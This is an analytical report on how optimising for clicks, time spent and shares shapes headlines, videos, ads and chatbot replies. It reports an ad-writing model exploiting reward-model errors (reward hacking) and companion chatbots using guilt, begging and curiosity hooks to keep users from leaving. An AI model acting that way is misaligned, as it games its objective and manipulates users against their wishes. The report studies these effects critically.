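Peters and colleagues (2026) found that numerals in headlines also raise click-through rates in the Upworthy tests, by 5.2% after controls. Jiwoo Jung and Daecheol An cite this result in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, a preprint from November 2026. In their own analysis of Upworthy's later tests, headlines with a question mark lost more often than headlines without one for the same article.

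Even together, these features explain only a little of why one headline gets more clicks than another. In one test that Robertson and colleagues reproduce, a headline that asked readers to imagine being raped at work and silenced by their boss had a click-through rate of 0.92%. Another for the same story, which asked readers who support the troops to give up 12 minutes, had 0.21%. Negative words, at 2.3% each, could not plausibly account for this fourfold difference. The second headline also doesn't indicate what the story is about.

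None of these studies measured whether the headlines were accurate, so they can't test the prediction that headlines will promise more than the article delivers.

### How much a headline should give away

Earlier experiments on curiosity-gap headlines contradicted each other. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias collected nine results, of which three showed that such headlines put readers off, two showed that they attracted readers, and four showed no clear effect. They suggest that the results conflicted because the experiments sorted headlines into two kinds, curiosity and summary, when headlines actually vary by degree in how much information they give. In laboratory studies of trivia questions, people are most curious about an answer when they are about 50% confident that they know it, and less curious when they have no idea or are nearly certain. If headlines work the same way, giving more information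 should increase clicks up to a point and then reduce them.

To test this, they scored each Upworthy headline for concreteness by averaging the scores of its words. An existing dictionary rates 40,000 English words and phrases by how far they refer to something people can perceive. For example, "tomato" scores 5, "sound" 3.7 and "idea" 1.62. The names of people, places and organisations also score 5. The headline scores correlated at 0.61 with the judgements of 176 people who rated 320 headlines.

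In 8,977 tests, a more concrete headline got more clicks when the other headlines in the same test were vague, but fewer when they were already concrete. The formula h(1 − h) predicts this pattern, which implies that a click optimiser shouldn't withhold as much information as possible.

Concreteness is an imperfect measure of how much of the story a headline gives away. In another test that Robertson and colleagues reproduce, one headline mentioned a little girl, five cartoons and a heartbreaking answer, all concrete details, but didn't reveal the answer. Its click-through rate was 0.83%, compared with 1.10% for a headline that mentioned neither the girl nor the cartoons and said only that the writer had known which one "she" would pick and it was still crushing.

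### Opinions about clicks and actual clicks

Editors and, increasingly, language models can guess which headline will win without running a test. Jung and An measured how good such guesses are by giving Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, the same task with and without training on real clicks. They left out headline tests with faulty randomisation, trained the model on the remaining tests from before October 2014 and evaluated it on the later ones. From each later test, they took the two headlines with the same image and lead paragraph whose click-through rates differed most clearly, which gave 2,892 pairs.

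The untrained model, asked which headline it would click, picked the real winner in 53.7% of pairs, barely better than chance. After training on how clicks were divided among the headlines in each test, the same model was right in 86.5% of pairs. A second training method, based on raw counts of views and clicks, reached 87.4%, which is within the margin of error of the first.

| Who or what picks the headline | Pairs right | Correlation between a question mark and being picked |
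|---|---|---|
| Real readers | – | −0.174 |
| Qwen3-8B, asked which it would click | 53.7% | +0.075 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked which got more clicks | 72.1% | −0.072 |
| Simple classifier trained on clicks | 74.7% | −0.161 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on clicks | 86.5% | −0.176 |

The difference is clearest for question marks. At most a quarter of the pairs contained a question headline, so the correlation of −0.174 implies that where only one headline was a question, it lost about two times in three. The untrained model picked the question nearly six times in ten. It still favoured questions when asked which headline had got the higher click-through rate, so asking it to play a reader didn't cause the error. Opus 5.5, a much stronger commercial model from Anthropic, preferred headlines that weren't questions, but less than half as strongly as readers did.

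One pair concerned an article about Batman's mental health. The headline that named Batman and ended in a question had a click rate of 0.27%. The other, in which an unnamed woman says that "this superhero" has a mental illness, had 1.20%. Both untrained models wrongly picked the first. Jung and An chose this pair to illustrate the error, so it is not a typical case.

Better prompting closed little of the gap. Opus 5.5 with more time to reason and five votes per pair reached 73.7% on a subset of 600 pairs, and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 reached 71.2% after seeing ten similar pairs with their results. A Qwen model with only 0.6 billion parameters, trained on the clicks, reached 83.2%. Access to data on what readers do seems to matter more here than a model's general ability.

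A developer training a model to write headlines needs a scorer that predicts which drafts will do well, because testing every draft on real readers would take too long. If the scores come from a language model's opinion, the headline model may learn to write questions that readers then ignore. A scorer trained on clicks would steer it away from questions and towards first-person wording, numerals and longer headlines, which tended to win the real tests. The content signature of a click-trained model should therefore reflect what readers do, even where editors and language models believe something else. The click-trained scorer would also not learn to judge the article's quality, because each comparison in its training data held the article constant. If the less accurate headline won, the scorer would learn to score it higher.

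Jung and An didn't test using their model to score headlines for a writer. Their data are more than ten years old, come from one publisher, and include only the easier pairs, those with clear winners. The base model may have seen the published headlines before, although it could complete only 0.17% of them word for word and recalled winners no better than losers. They didn't test human readers, so it is unknown whether people would misjudge their own clicks in the same way. Training also gave no advantage on a set of clicks from Microsoft's news site when the models could see which headlines a reader had clicked before. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

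### Meta's click-trained ad writer

Meta had already trained a model to write ad text using data on clicks, and released it to advertisers. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes the model, AdLlama, which is used in a tool that suggests variations on an advertiser's text. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore the suggestions. An earlier version of the tool used a model trained to imitate example ads, some written by contractors and some by a larger model.

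Training had two stages. Advertisers had long been entering several versions of the same ad by hand, and Meta had records of how each version performed. From these the team built about seven million pairs of ads that differed only in the body text, each seen at least 2,000 times. They used the pairs to train a reward model, which gives any ad text y a score r(y), on the assumption that

P(ad 1 gets the higher click-through rate) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

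Two ads with equal scores are equally likely to be the better one, and an ad with a one-point lead has about a 73% chance. On new pairs the reward model picked the better ad about 57% of the time. Jung and An's 86.5% came from an easier test, because they used only pairs with a clear winner. An ad with 2,000 views and a 3% click-through rate has 60 clicks, give or take eight, so in many of Meta's pairs one ad may have done better only by luck.

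In the second stage the language model wrote ads, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring text more likely. The quantity it maximised was

r(y) − β × (drift from the original model) − α × (length of y)

where β and α set the size of the two penalties. The drift penalty keeps the model's output close to what it wrote before this training. The team added the length penalty because the model tended to write ads that were too long. Longer headlines also won more clicks at Upworthy, so the reward model may have learned a real preference that the writer then took too far.

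The penalties only partly solved the problem. The reward score kept rising during training, but after a certain point the ads became irrelevant or repetitive. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation, in which the writer exploits errors in the reward model instead of writing better ads. They stopped training early, using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements to choose the stopping point.

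The field test ran from 16 February to 25 April 2024 with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or an imitation model that had not been trained on clicks. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

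Better wording may not explain all of the increase in click-through rate. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations, though no more ads. This gave Meta's delivery system, which favours the variations that perform best, more to choose from. The extra variations might have raised the click-through rate somewhat even if AdLlama's texts had been no better on average.

The test didn't measure conversion, either in the advertisers' sense of a purchase or sign-up or in the sense of C, which is about belief. Jiang and colleagues report only clicks, views, ads and variations. They acknowledge that click-through rate is a proxy for the true goal of purchases per view, and say they used it because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. They still call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, which follows only if the extra people who clicked bought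 about as often as the others. With 6.7% more clicks, purchases per view would fall if purchases per click dropped by more than 6.3%. The training objective didn't reward the model for describing the product truthfully, so the main safeguard was that an advertiser had to approve each text.

### Do readers learn?

Clickbait should become less effective if readers learn from disappointment. A publisher that tricks its readers today would get fewer clicks next month, so optimising for clicks over a whole year would give the publisher a reason to write accurate headlines.

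There is some evidence that this happens. Robertson and colleagues found that Upworthy's click-through rates fell over time, by about 27% for each standard deviation of the site's age. They infer that its headlines worked best while the style was new, though changes in the audience or page layout could also explain at least part of the fall. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?* (Wasike, 2026) reports an experiment in which training American social media users to detect clickbait made them engage with it less. The training improved their detection on the clickbait headlines but not on the full mixture of clickbait and ordinary ones, which suggests that some of them became more suspicious of all headlines. Wasike also cites research in which continued exposure made clickbait headlines more believable, which counts against the objection.

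But even if readers learn, a headline test can't detect it. A disappointed reader is less likely to click on the next article, but this lowers the click-through rate of every headline in that article's test equally. Readers may also come to distrust a style of headline rather than a publisher, in which case competitors lose clicks too. Clickbait can therefore keep winning each test while the click-through rate of the whole site declines.

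The wording that won stayed much the same over time. Jung and An trained their simple classifier only on tests from before 25 June 2013 and applied it to pairs from 2015. It was right for 73.1% of them, compared with 76.3% after training on all the earlier data, and more than half of that 3.2-point drop came from having fewer training examples. However, people who had tired of Upworthy by 2015 had presumably stopped visiting the site, so they would not have been in the tests.

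Platforms had more power than readers to make clickbait unprofitable. In August 2014 Khalid El-Arini and Joyce Tang announced that Facebook would use two signals to show fewer clickbait links in its News Feed. The first was how long people spent away from Facebook after clicking a link, since those who came straight back had probably not found what they wanted. The second was how many people discussed or shared a link compared with how many clicked it. This added rough measures of K and T to Facebook's ranking, a change similar to YouTube's earlier move away from clicks.

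For a publisher, this changed the part of E that headline tests don't measure. Suppose a curiosity-gap headline gets 20% more clicks per view, but Facebook shows it to 30% fewer people. E is then multiplied by 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, so the headline loses 16% of its readers on Facebook, even though it would still win a test on the publisher's own site.

It is hard to tell how much the 2014 change reduced clickbait, because other things happened at about the same time. Other publishers copied Upworthy's style, which made it less distinctive. In March 2015 Upworthy co-founder Peter Koechley apologised, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year", and promised to change. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias credit Facebook with ending the wide use of curiosity-gap headlines. But in 2016, as Matias and colleagues note, Facebook announced another adjustment to make Upworthy-style headlines less visible,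 so the first was evidently not enough.

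## Optimising for time spent: from watch time to chatbots

People stop reading or watching because they have what they came for or because they no longer expect to get it soon enough. Delaying both increases dwell time, so we should expect content optimised for dwell time to put the answer late, raise a new question before settling the last one, and add material in between. We should also expect it to be easy to read, to keep the reader tense about what comes next, and to make stopping awkward, for example by asking a question that a polite person would feel obliged to answer.

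Outright deception should be less effective at increasing time spent than at winning a headline test. A viewer who realises after ten seconds that a video isn't what the thumbnail promised will leave, adding almost no watch time. But a true answer that fits in one sentence also ends the visit. Optimising for time spent should therefore favour vague and unresolved content more than false content, though falsehoods should survive where the audience notices them late or never.

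### Minutes and finishers

An optimiser can raise the average time spent without raising retention. Suppose one viewer in ten leaves after each minute of a video. If the video lasts n minutes, the fraction who reach the last minute (K) is 0.9^(n−1), and the average number of minutes watched is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1) = (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

Each extra minute adds a term to this sum, so the average rises, but it also multiplies K by 0.9.

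| Version | Viewers who leave after each minute | K | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10% | 0.66 | 4.1 |
| 5 minutes, more engaging | 5% | 0.81 | 4.5 |
| padded to 10 minutes | 10% | 0.39 | 6.5 |
| padded to 20 minutes | 10% | 0.14 | 8.8 |

Improving the video so that half as many people leave each minute raises K by 24% but average time by only 10%. Padding it to ten minutes raises average time by 59% but lowers K by 41%, and R also falls by 41% if the other factors stay the same. Optimising for minutes would therefore favour padding the video, while optimising the product would favour improving it.

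Padding that is dull enough reduces average watch time. In the ten-minute version, the average falls below the original 4.1 minutes if more than about 22.5% of viewers leave each minute. Optimising the fraction of viewers who finish instead rewards shortening the video, since everybody finishes a video that is short enough, even if it is too short to convince anyone.

### Why YouTube stopped counting views

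In March 2012, YouTube began to favour watch time over views when suggesting videos, and it did the same for search results that October. Search had previously relied mainly on hits and likes, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Optimizes Search Results By Factoring In Time Watched* (2012). In an August post to video makers, YouTube said the old system had favoured videos that attracted clicks, including those with "cleavage thumbnails", over videos that people watched.

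The company also had a commercial reason. People were watching more than four billion hours of YouTube a month, but the average household still watched several hours of television a day, and YouTube wanted some of that time. More viewing also meant more revenue for the people who made the videos.

YouTube summed up the result of the search change as "less clicking, more watching", without giving figures. A system that selects for watch time should produce more of it, so the increase doesn't show that viewers were better off. YouTube, however, wrote that more watching was a sign of happier viewers.

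Some video makers had already tried to exploit the new ranking. A few shortened their videos to raise the percentage watched. YouTube said this wouldn't help because its target was the length of the whole viewing session, including whatever people watched next. Others made their videos longer. YouTube warned them that viewers may not sit through a comedy sketch that drags on, which is the same condition that makes padding fail in the example above. We can't tell from the post how often padding worked.

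Four years later, YouTube's engineers described the ranking system in more detail in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016). They wrote that ranking by click-through rate "often promotes deceptive videos that the user does not complete" (quoted in Tubefilter, 2017). Their system ranked videos roughly by expected watch time per impression, where an impression is one showing of the video to a viewer. This is the chance of a click multiplied by the average watch time after a click. A video that 10% of viewers click and then abandon after one minute scores 0.1 minutes. A video that 4% click and then watch for five minutes scores 0.2 minutes, so it ranks higher.

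As Tubefilter pointed out, viewers still have to click on a video before it can accumulate any watch time. If viewers of the first video took two and a half minutes to realise that the thumbnail had misled them, it would score 0.25 and rank highest. Ranking by watch time therefore lowers a misleading video's score more when viewers notice the deception sooner.

Publishers of text were also moving towards optimising for time spent. In *Beyond Clicks* (2014), Yi and colleagues at Yahoo proposed dwell time as a sign of how relevant an item was to a particular reader. They adjusted it for device and context, since the same number of seconds can mean different things on a phone and on a desktop.

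### What keeps people reading

The best evidence on which wording holds readers comes from *What Holds Attention?* (Berger, Moe and Schweidel, 2023). The figures here are from its draft, *Linguistic Drivers of Content Consumption*, which covers 649,129 visits to 35,448 articles on nine sites over two weeks. Code on each page recorded how far down the reader scrolled, which gave about seven million cases in which a reader either went on to the next paragraph or stopped.

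They then estimated how a paragraph's wording changed the odds that a person would keep reading, allowing for topic, publisher, device, paragraph length and how much the person had already read. The effects of increasing each feature by one standard deviation, converted to percentages, were as follows.

| Feature of the paragraph | Change in the odds of reading on |
|---|---|
| shorter words and sentences | +7.3% |
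| simpler grammar | +5.2% |
| concrete words | +4.7% |
| anxious language | +4.3% |
| familiar words | +2.9% |
| angry language | +1.1% |
| sad language | −3.5% |

These effects are small for a single paragraph, but they compound because K is the product of the chances that a reader continues after each paragraph. Readers were about 25% more likely to finish an article with shorter words and sentences, and about 14% more likely to finish one with more anxious language.

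Berger and his co-authors attribute the pattern to arousal and uncertainty. Anxious people are alert and don't know what will happen, so they read on to find out. Angry people are alert but usually sure of what they are angry about, while sadness involves little arousal. Negative language as a whole raised the odds by only 0.6%, so the preference for negative words in Upworthy's headlines doesn't fully extend to what people read after clicking.

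The wording that keeps people reading also differs from the wording they share. The draft cites earlier research in which brands' posts got more likes and shares when they used words that express certainty, such as "always". Readers of articles were more likely to keep reading after tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps", though the effect was only 0.6%. This fits the prediction that a system optimising for time spent will leave questions open.

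Two experiments support a causal effect of emotion on the desire to keep reading. In the first, roughly 300 people read the opening of an article about falling share prices, in versions that differed by four emotion words. After the anxious version, 80% chose to read the rest, compared with 71% after the angry one and 52% after the sad one. In the second, 248 people wrote about a time when they had felt excited, hopeful or content, then read the same paragraph about wireless charging. The emotion apparently doesn't have to be related to the article, since interest in reading more averaged 4.4 on a seven-point scale in the excited group, 4.2 in the hopeful group and 3.6 in the content group.

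Neither the field data nor the experiments measured accuracy. A story's tone can change while its facts stay the same, but two of the four words altered in the share-price article were inside a quotation from an investor, so a real editor couldn't have changed them honestly.

The field data also measure scrolling depth, which is close to K, so they can't show whether padding increases minutes. Simple prose may reduce the time per paragraph while increasing the number of paragraphs read. The data exclude visits with fewer than two scrolls or clicks, which removes most of the people who opened an article and left at once. Wording also matters less for some media than for others, since in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* nothing that used text alone predicted watch time much better than chance.

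To see what a recommender would do with such readers, Berger and his co-authors simulated 10,000 users and an algorithm that repeated whatever had held each user's attention. When users had no general preference for anxious items, the share of these items stayed at about half of recommendations. When the average user was drawn to them, it rose to 63% after ten rounds. The researchers warn in *The Challenge of Keeping an Audience Engaged*, a 2023 summary for marketers, that training algorithms for sustained attention may promote angry and anxious content. An effect in this direction is plausible, but the simulation probably exaggerates its size. It multiplied the typical user's odds of engaging by 2.7 when an item was anxious, a much stronger effect than they found in real readers.

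### Chatbots selected for longer conversations

Unlike an article, a conversation with a chatbot lasts as long as the user keeps replying. K has no obvious meaning for such a conversation, so developers who want to retain users have to choose between metrics such as conversation length and the number of users who return.

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues compared the two on Chai, an app where people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. For each message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies, a second model scored them, and the app sent the one with the highest score. The team trained three versions of the scoring model on records of real conversations. One predicted whether the conversation would continue after a reply, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply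 without asking the chatbot to try again, and the third predicted both. The team gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared these groups with users whose chatbots had no scoring model.

| What the scoring model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
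| both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Selecting replies that kept the conversation going lengthened conversations the most, but it brought back only half as many extra users as selecting replies that people didn't reject. If the paper's margins of about 4.5 points on each figure for returning users are standard errors, this difference is about two standard errors, so it could be due to chance but probably isn't.

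Users' ratings were a poor guide to conversation length. A scoring model that picked replies likely to get the top rating of four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. One that avoided replies likely to get one or two stars lengthened them by 9.8%. About 84% of ratings were four stars, so the top rating didn't distinguish much between replies.

Irvine and colleagues don't describe the replies that won, so their results can't confirm the predicted signature. They also didn't measure whether users were happier or whether the replies were accurate. They assumed people talk for longer and return more often when they find a chatbot captivating. The paper comes from the company that runs the app and seems unfinished, with an "X" in place of some numbers.

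*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports a related pattern for Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot. The 10% of users with the longest conversations had fewer conversations, and the 10% with the most conversations had shorter ones. This is only a correlation, and it would appear if people with limited free time simply divided it differently, some into a few long conversations and others into many short ones. On Chai, selecting for longer conversations also increased return visits, but by less than the alternatives did.

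### Holding users at the goodbye

A user's goodbye clearly signals to a chatbot that the conversation is about to end. If the chatbot is optimised for conversation length, its reply at this point can add more time than a reply at almost any other.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then sent a farewell, 200 times on each app. Two coders looked for replies that used emotional tactics to keep the user from leaving. They found such replies in 59% of conversations on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. They found none on Flourish, a wellness app that is run by a public benefit corporation and sold no premium features at the time.

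The difference between Flourish and the others is consistent with commercial incentives causing the behaviour, but six apps are too few to establish this. Chai had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps, even though its company had published a method for lengthening conversations. The audit also can't show how the replies arose. Many of these apps imitate fictional characters, and their replies may be clingy because the stories in their training data contain clingy characters.

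To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five replies modelled on the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The friendly farewell was slightly different in this experiment.

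| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Seconds spent after it | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain farewell | – | 16 | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 | 43 |
| grabs the user by the arm | 13% | 63 | 74 |
| demands an answer | 20% | 55 | 60 |
| complains that the user is leaving already | 34% | 43 | 48 |
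| begs the user to stay because it needs them | 21% | 42 | 70 |

People stayed six times as long after a reply that promised one more thing as they did after a plain farewell. That promise, which uses the same technique as a curiosity-gap headline, was the only manipulative reply whose effect on time spent could be traced to curiosity. Anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after the manipulative replies, but not the extra time, apparently because angry people wrote a short rebuke and left.

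The most common tactic in the audit, complaining that the user was leaving too soon, was among the least effective in the experiment. A system whose goodbyes had been thoroughly optimised for time spent would presumably have used the hook, the most effective tactic, so the apps may have been much less manipulative than they could have been.

The hook also added only 82 seconds, or about 9%, to a 15-minute conversation, and users spent some of that time hearing the promised "one more thing". In records from three other chatbots, users said goodbye in only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, though they did so more often in long ones.

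Another experiment with 1,160 people compared the hook with a plain farewell after five or 15 minutes of conversation. The hook worked equally well after both, so it doesn't seem to depend on a relationship with the chatbot. It increased curiosity by about 15 to 18 points out of 100 but didn't detectably change how much people expected to enjoy the rest of the conversation.

### Is time a better objective than clicks?

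A click takes almost no time, but watching a video takes time the person could have spent on another, so watch time is better evidence that they value the content. It also depends on what comes after the click. Of these two objectives, YouTube had good reason to prefer time, at least for entertainment. Time is a worse guide for a question with a short answer, because readers may stay longer on a page when they can't find the answer.

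Critics reply that a minute counts the same whether people spend it out of enjoyment or compulsion. The goodbye experiments support this criticism. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters of them the user said again that they wanted to leave. About 43% of users replied politely, including one who reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough". Time spent this way is poor evidence that people value the conversation.

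It is less clear how much harm such time does, because none of these studies followed people afterwards to see whether they were better or worse off. De Freitas and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness, so more time with one may sometimes help.

Counting return visits avoids part of the problem, because people decide whether to come back after they have left the conversation. Optimising for return visits should remove the replies that beg or threaten, since these made people say they would quit the app. That reason doesn't apply to the hook, which held people longest and didn't measurably increase their intention to leave. But people reported that intention after reading a single exchange with a fictional app, and they might lose patience with the same hook if they met it every night. Counting return visits also doesn't separate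 people who come back gladly from those who come back out of compulsion.

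## Optimising for sharing: from viral marketing to social feeds

Clicking and reading are private, but sharing shows an item to people the sharer knows, under the sharer's name. People therefore have reason to consider how sharing will reflect on them and what the recipients will get from it. They share if the benefits to themselves and the recipients outweigh the effort and the risk of looking foolish.

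Optimising for shares should favour items that show which group a person belongs to, or that express outrage at a wrong, because these most improve the sharer's image among like-minded people. Items that help the recipient, such as a recipe or a warning about a scam, should also do well. Items that agitate or delight people should do well too, because people in those states are more ready to act than people who are calm or sad.

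A headline written for shares should also make the whole point by itself, whereas one written for clicks withholds part of the story. "Council closes last public pool" works as a complaint even if nobody opens the link, but "You won't believe what the council just did" doesn't.

The risk of looking foolish keeps shared content accurate only if the sharer's contacts can spot an error and would point it out. Friends soon notice that a recommended restaurant has closed, but they rarely check a damaging story about a politician they all dislike. We should therefore expect content optimised for sharing to be fairly accurate on practical matters and least accurate about a group's opponents.

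### Big-seed marketing

Marketers tried to optimise for sharing before the large social platforms existed. They hoped for an R above one, so that a message sent to a few people would reach millions. Watts and colleagues considered this unrealistic because nobody could produce such messages reliably. In one contest, a room of experts failed to predict which of 60 websites would get the most page views, and people who had created one viral hit rarely created another.

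Their alternative, big-seed marketing, can be profitable at any R above zero, because sharing adds to an audience the company has already bought. They give results for three campaigns that used ForwardTrack, software that showed participants how many people they had brought in.

| Campaign | Seed | Extra people reached | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-water detergent | 960,954 | 40,679 | 0.041 |
| Gun-control petition | 22,582 | 31,590 | 0.583 |
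| Hurricane Katrina benefit | 7,064 | 23,544 | 0.769 |

The detergent campaign had by far the lowest R but reached the most extra people, because its seed was so large. The order of the R values fits the prediction about why people share. Oxygen, a cable channel, donated a dollar to hurricane relief for each participant, up to $25,000, so passing on the message could raise money for the relief effort. Signing a petition shows where a person stands, while recommending a detergent does little for a person's image. But three campaigns with different audiences are weak evidence, and overloaded servers limited the detergent campaign.

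Big-seed marketing is also less predictable than it sounds. The seven Huffington Post advertisements received 7.3 times the views their advertiser had paid for, but one of them accounted for 74% of the extra views. Without that one, the multiple falls to 2.9. Some of the extra views came from free publicity, so the R values overstate how much readers shared the advertisements.

The seed size needed depends on the message. In *Seeding Viral Content*, Liu-Thompkins found that higher-quality viral videos had less need for a large seed. The best people to start with had strong ties to the sender, and those with the most connections were not ideal.

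### How rarely chains grow long

In *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (2012), Goel, Watts and Goldstein measured how much of the spread of online products and content came from chains of sharing. They studied seven cases, including news stories and videos on Twitter, an online game, a Facebook app and a paid phone service. For each case they built trees that started with a person who adopted the item independently and branched to the people who got it from them. Adopting meant posting the link, playing the game or buying the service.

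Between 73% and 96% of the trees contained only the first person. The average tree had between 1.1 and 1.4 people, which by the formula 1/(1 − R) implies an R between about 0.09 and 0.29. Only 1% to 6% of adoptions happened more than one step from the start of a tree. In four of the cases, including both sets of Twitter data, the researchers inferred who had influenced whom from the order in which connected people adopted. Friends often like the same things anyway, so these figures probably overstate the effect of sharing.

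The data contained no epidemics, though rare ones could have accounted for most of the spread, as they do with influenza. The four largest trees were all shallow. Two were for the same new Justin Bieber video, and in two of the four nearly everybody got the link from a single user with a very large following.

Viral hits might be too rare to appear in a sample of that size, so Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2015) collected nearly a billion trees from a year of Twitter links for *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*. The average tree size was again 1.3, and about 99% of posts came from the people who introduced an item or their immediate followers. This implies an R of about 0.23, far below the 0.90 that Gleeson and colleagues found in a sample that favoured widely spread links.

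Only one tree in 4,000 reached 100 posts. For these trees, the researchers calculated structural virality, the average number of steps between two people in the same tree. If everybody reposts from one source, any two reposters are two steps apart, so the value is close to 2. Long branching chains give higher values.

| Type of content | Median structural virality of large trees | Correlation with size |
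|---|---|---|
| Pictures and videos | below 3, even above 10,000 posts | about 0 |
| News | about 3 at 100 posts, below 8 at 3,000 | 0.2 |
| Petitions | 7 to 8 | 0.04 |

Popular pictures and videos mostly spread through one or a few accounts with large audiences. Petitions spread more through chains of shares, perhaps because few accounts with large followings promote them. Trees of the same size varied widely in shape. A few had long chains with no dominant source, so viral spread does occur.

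Later data show a similar pattern. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) reports that very large cascades grew mainly by broadcast, both on the Chinese platform Weibo and in citations between scientific papers. *Finding polarised communities and tracking information diffusion on Twitter* (2023) reports that the typical cascade about the Irish abortion referendum went only one step beyond its source.

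At an R of 0.23, raising T by 10% increases total posts by only 3%, while getting 10% more people to post the item initially increases them by 10%. Direct exposure therefore matters about three times as much as onward transmission for a typical link. But the 0.23 average includes huge numbers of links that nobody tried to spread, and T matters more for a publisher whose items already spread well.

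Shares also differ greatly in value, since a celebrity's repost may bring thousands of new readers and an ordinary user's none. T counts both reposts equally, and the difference appears in E. A publisher might therefore gain more by interesting a few people with large audiences than by making an item slightly more shareable for everyone.

### What people e-mailed from the *New York Times*

Before social feeds became the main place to share news, readers often e-mailed articles to each other. Berger and Milkman (2011), in *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, recorded all 6,956 articles that appeared on the *New York Times* home page between 30 August and 30 November 2008. Every 15 minutes, a program checked the paper's list of the articles most e-mailed in the past 24 hours, and one in five of the recorded articles made the list.

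Software counted the positive and negative words in every article, and people rated 2,566 of them for specific emotions, usefulness, interest and surprise. Berger and Milkman then estimated how each feature changed the probability of making the list, allowing for length, the author's fame, release time and how long the article had spent in each part of the home page. The table shows the effect of raising a feature from its average to one standard deviation above it.

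| Feature | Change in probability of making the list |
|---|---|
| anger | +34% |
| awe | +30% |
| practical value | +30% |
| interest | +25% |
| anxiety | +21% |
| surprise | +14% |
| positive tone | +13% |
| sadness | −16% |

A 34% increase raises an article's chance from the average of 20% to about 27%. Berger and Milkman compare this increase with spending an extra 2.9 hours as the lead story, nearly four times the average time articles spent in that position.

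Anger and sadness are both negative, so their opposite effects support the prediction about arousal. The large effect of practical value supports the prediction about usefulness. The mix of features that increases sharing also differs from the mix that increases clicks or reading time. Positive words lowered click-through rates at Upworthy, but a positive tone increased e-mailing here. Simple prose helped hold readers in the study by Berger, Moe and Schweidel, but it had no clear effect on e-mailing.

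The most e-mailed list ranks articles by total e-mails, so it mixes T with the number of readers. Controlling for position on the home page removes only part of this problem, since an angry headline may attract more readers than a dull one in the same place. About 82% of readers' most recent shares went to friends or relatives, and people may send them different articles from those they post in public.

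Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of readership because everyone reads the assigned text. In one, 45 people each read one of two versions of a story about an airline that damaged a band's guitars. Their willingness to share it averaged 5.7 on a seven-point scale for the angrier version and 3.4 for the milder one. In another, 49 people read about a sausage company's new spokesman. Willingness to share averaged 4.0 when he was a rabbi and 2.9 when he was a farmer. In both experiments, people's reports of how active and fired up they felt statistically explained the difference.

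The guitar experiment also suggests how optimising for shares could reduce accuracy. In the angrier version, the baggage handlers seemed not to care and the airline refused to pay, while in the milder one the airline was willing to help with the cost. A writer covering a real incident can't choose which of these happened, so making the story this much angrier would mean misreporting the incident.

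### Facebook's 2018 change

On Facebook, shares also affect how many people see a post. In January 2018 the company announced that its News Feed would favour posts that led people, especially friends and relatives, to interact with each other. It called these "meaningful social interactions" and counted comments, reactions and shares towards them. Facebook made the change even though Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result.

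*Likes, comments, and shares of marine organism imagery on Facebook* describes a feed that gives comments and shares more weight than likes and clicks. Shared content then appears in more feeds, where more people can share it. If a 10% rise in sharing per reader also led Facebook to show the post to 10% more people, R would rise by 21%. A publisher on such a platform has much more reason to optimise for shares than the shallow chains on Twitter suggest.

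In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal Facebook documents about the effects of the change. The company's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage and sensationalism because such posts drew more comments and shares. Some European parties told Facebook they had shifted towards attacking opponents. Staff proposed that the system stop favouring posts it predicted people would reshare in long chains. Facebook did this for political and health content, but according to the documents Zuckerberg didn't want to extend the fix to other content if doing so would noticeably reduce interactions.

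Facebook replied that a ranking change had not caused the world's divisions, which it said had been growing for decades before the company existed. That may be true, but the charge in the documents was narrower and concerned the kinds of post that the ranking rewarded. On that point the internal research supports the prediction about outrage, though not conclusively, since the public saw only leaked extracts and the parties were explaining their own behaviour.

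### Sharing without reading

The product E × K × C × T leaves out people who share an item without opening it. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar, Snyder and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020, and found that people had shared about 75% of forwarded links without clicking on them.

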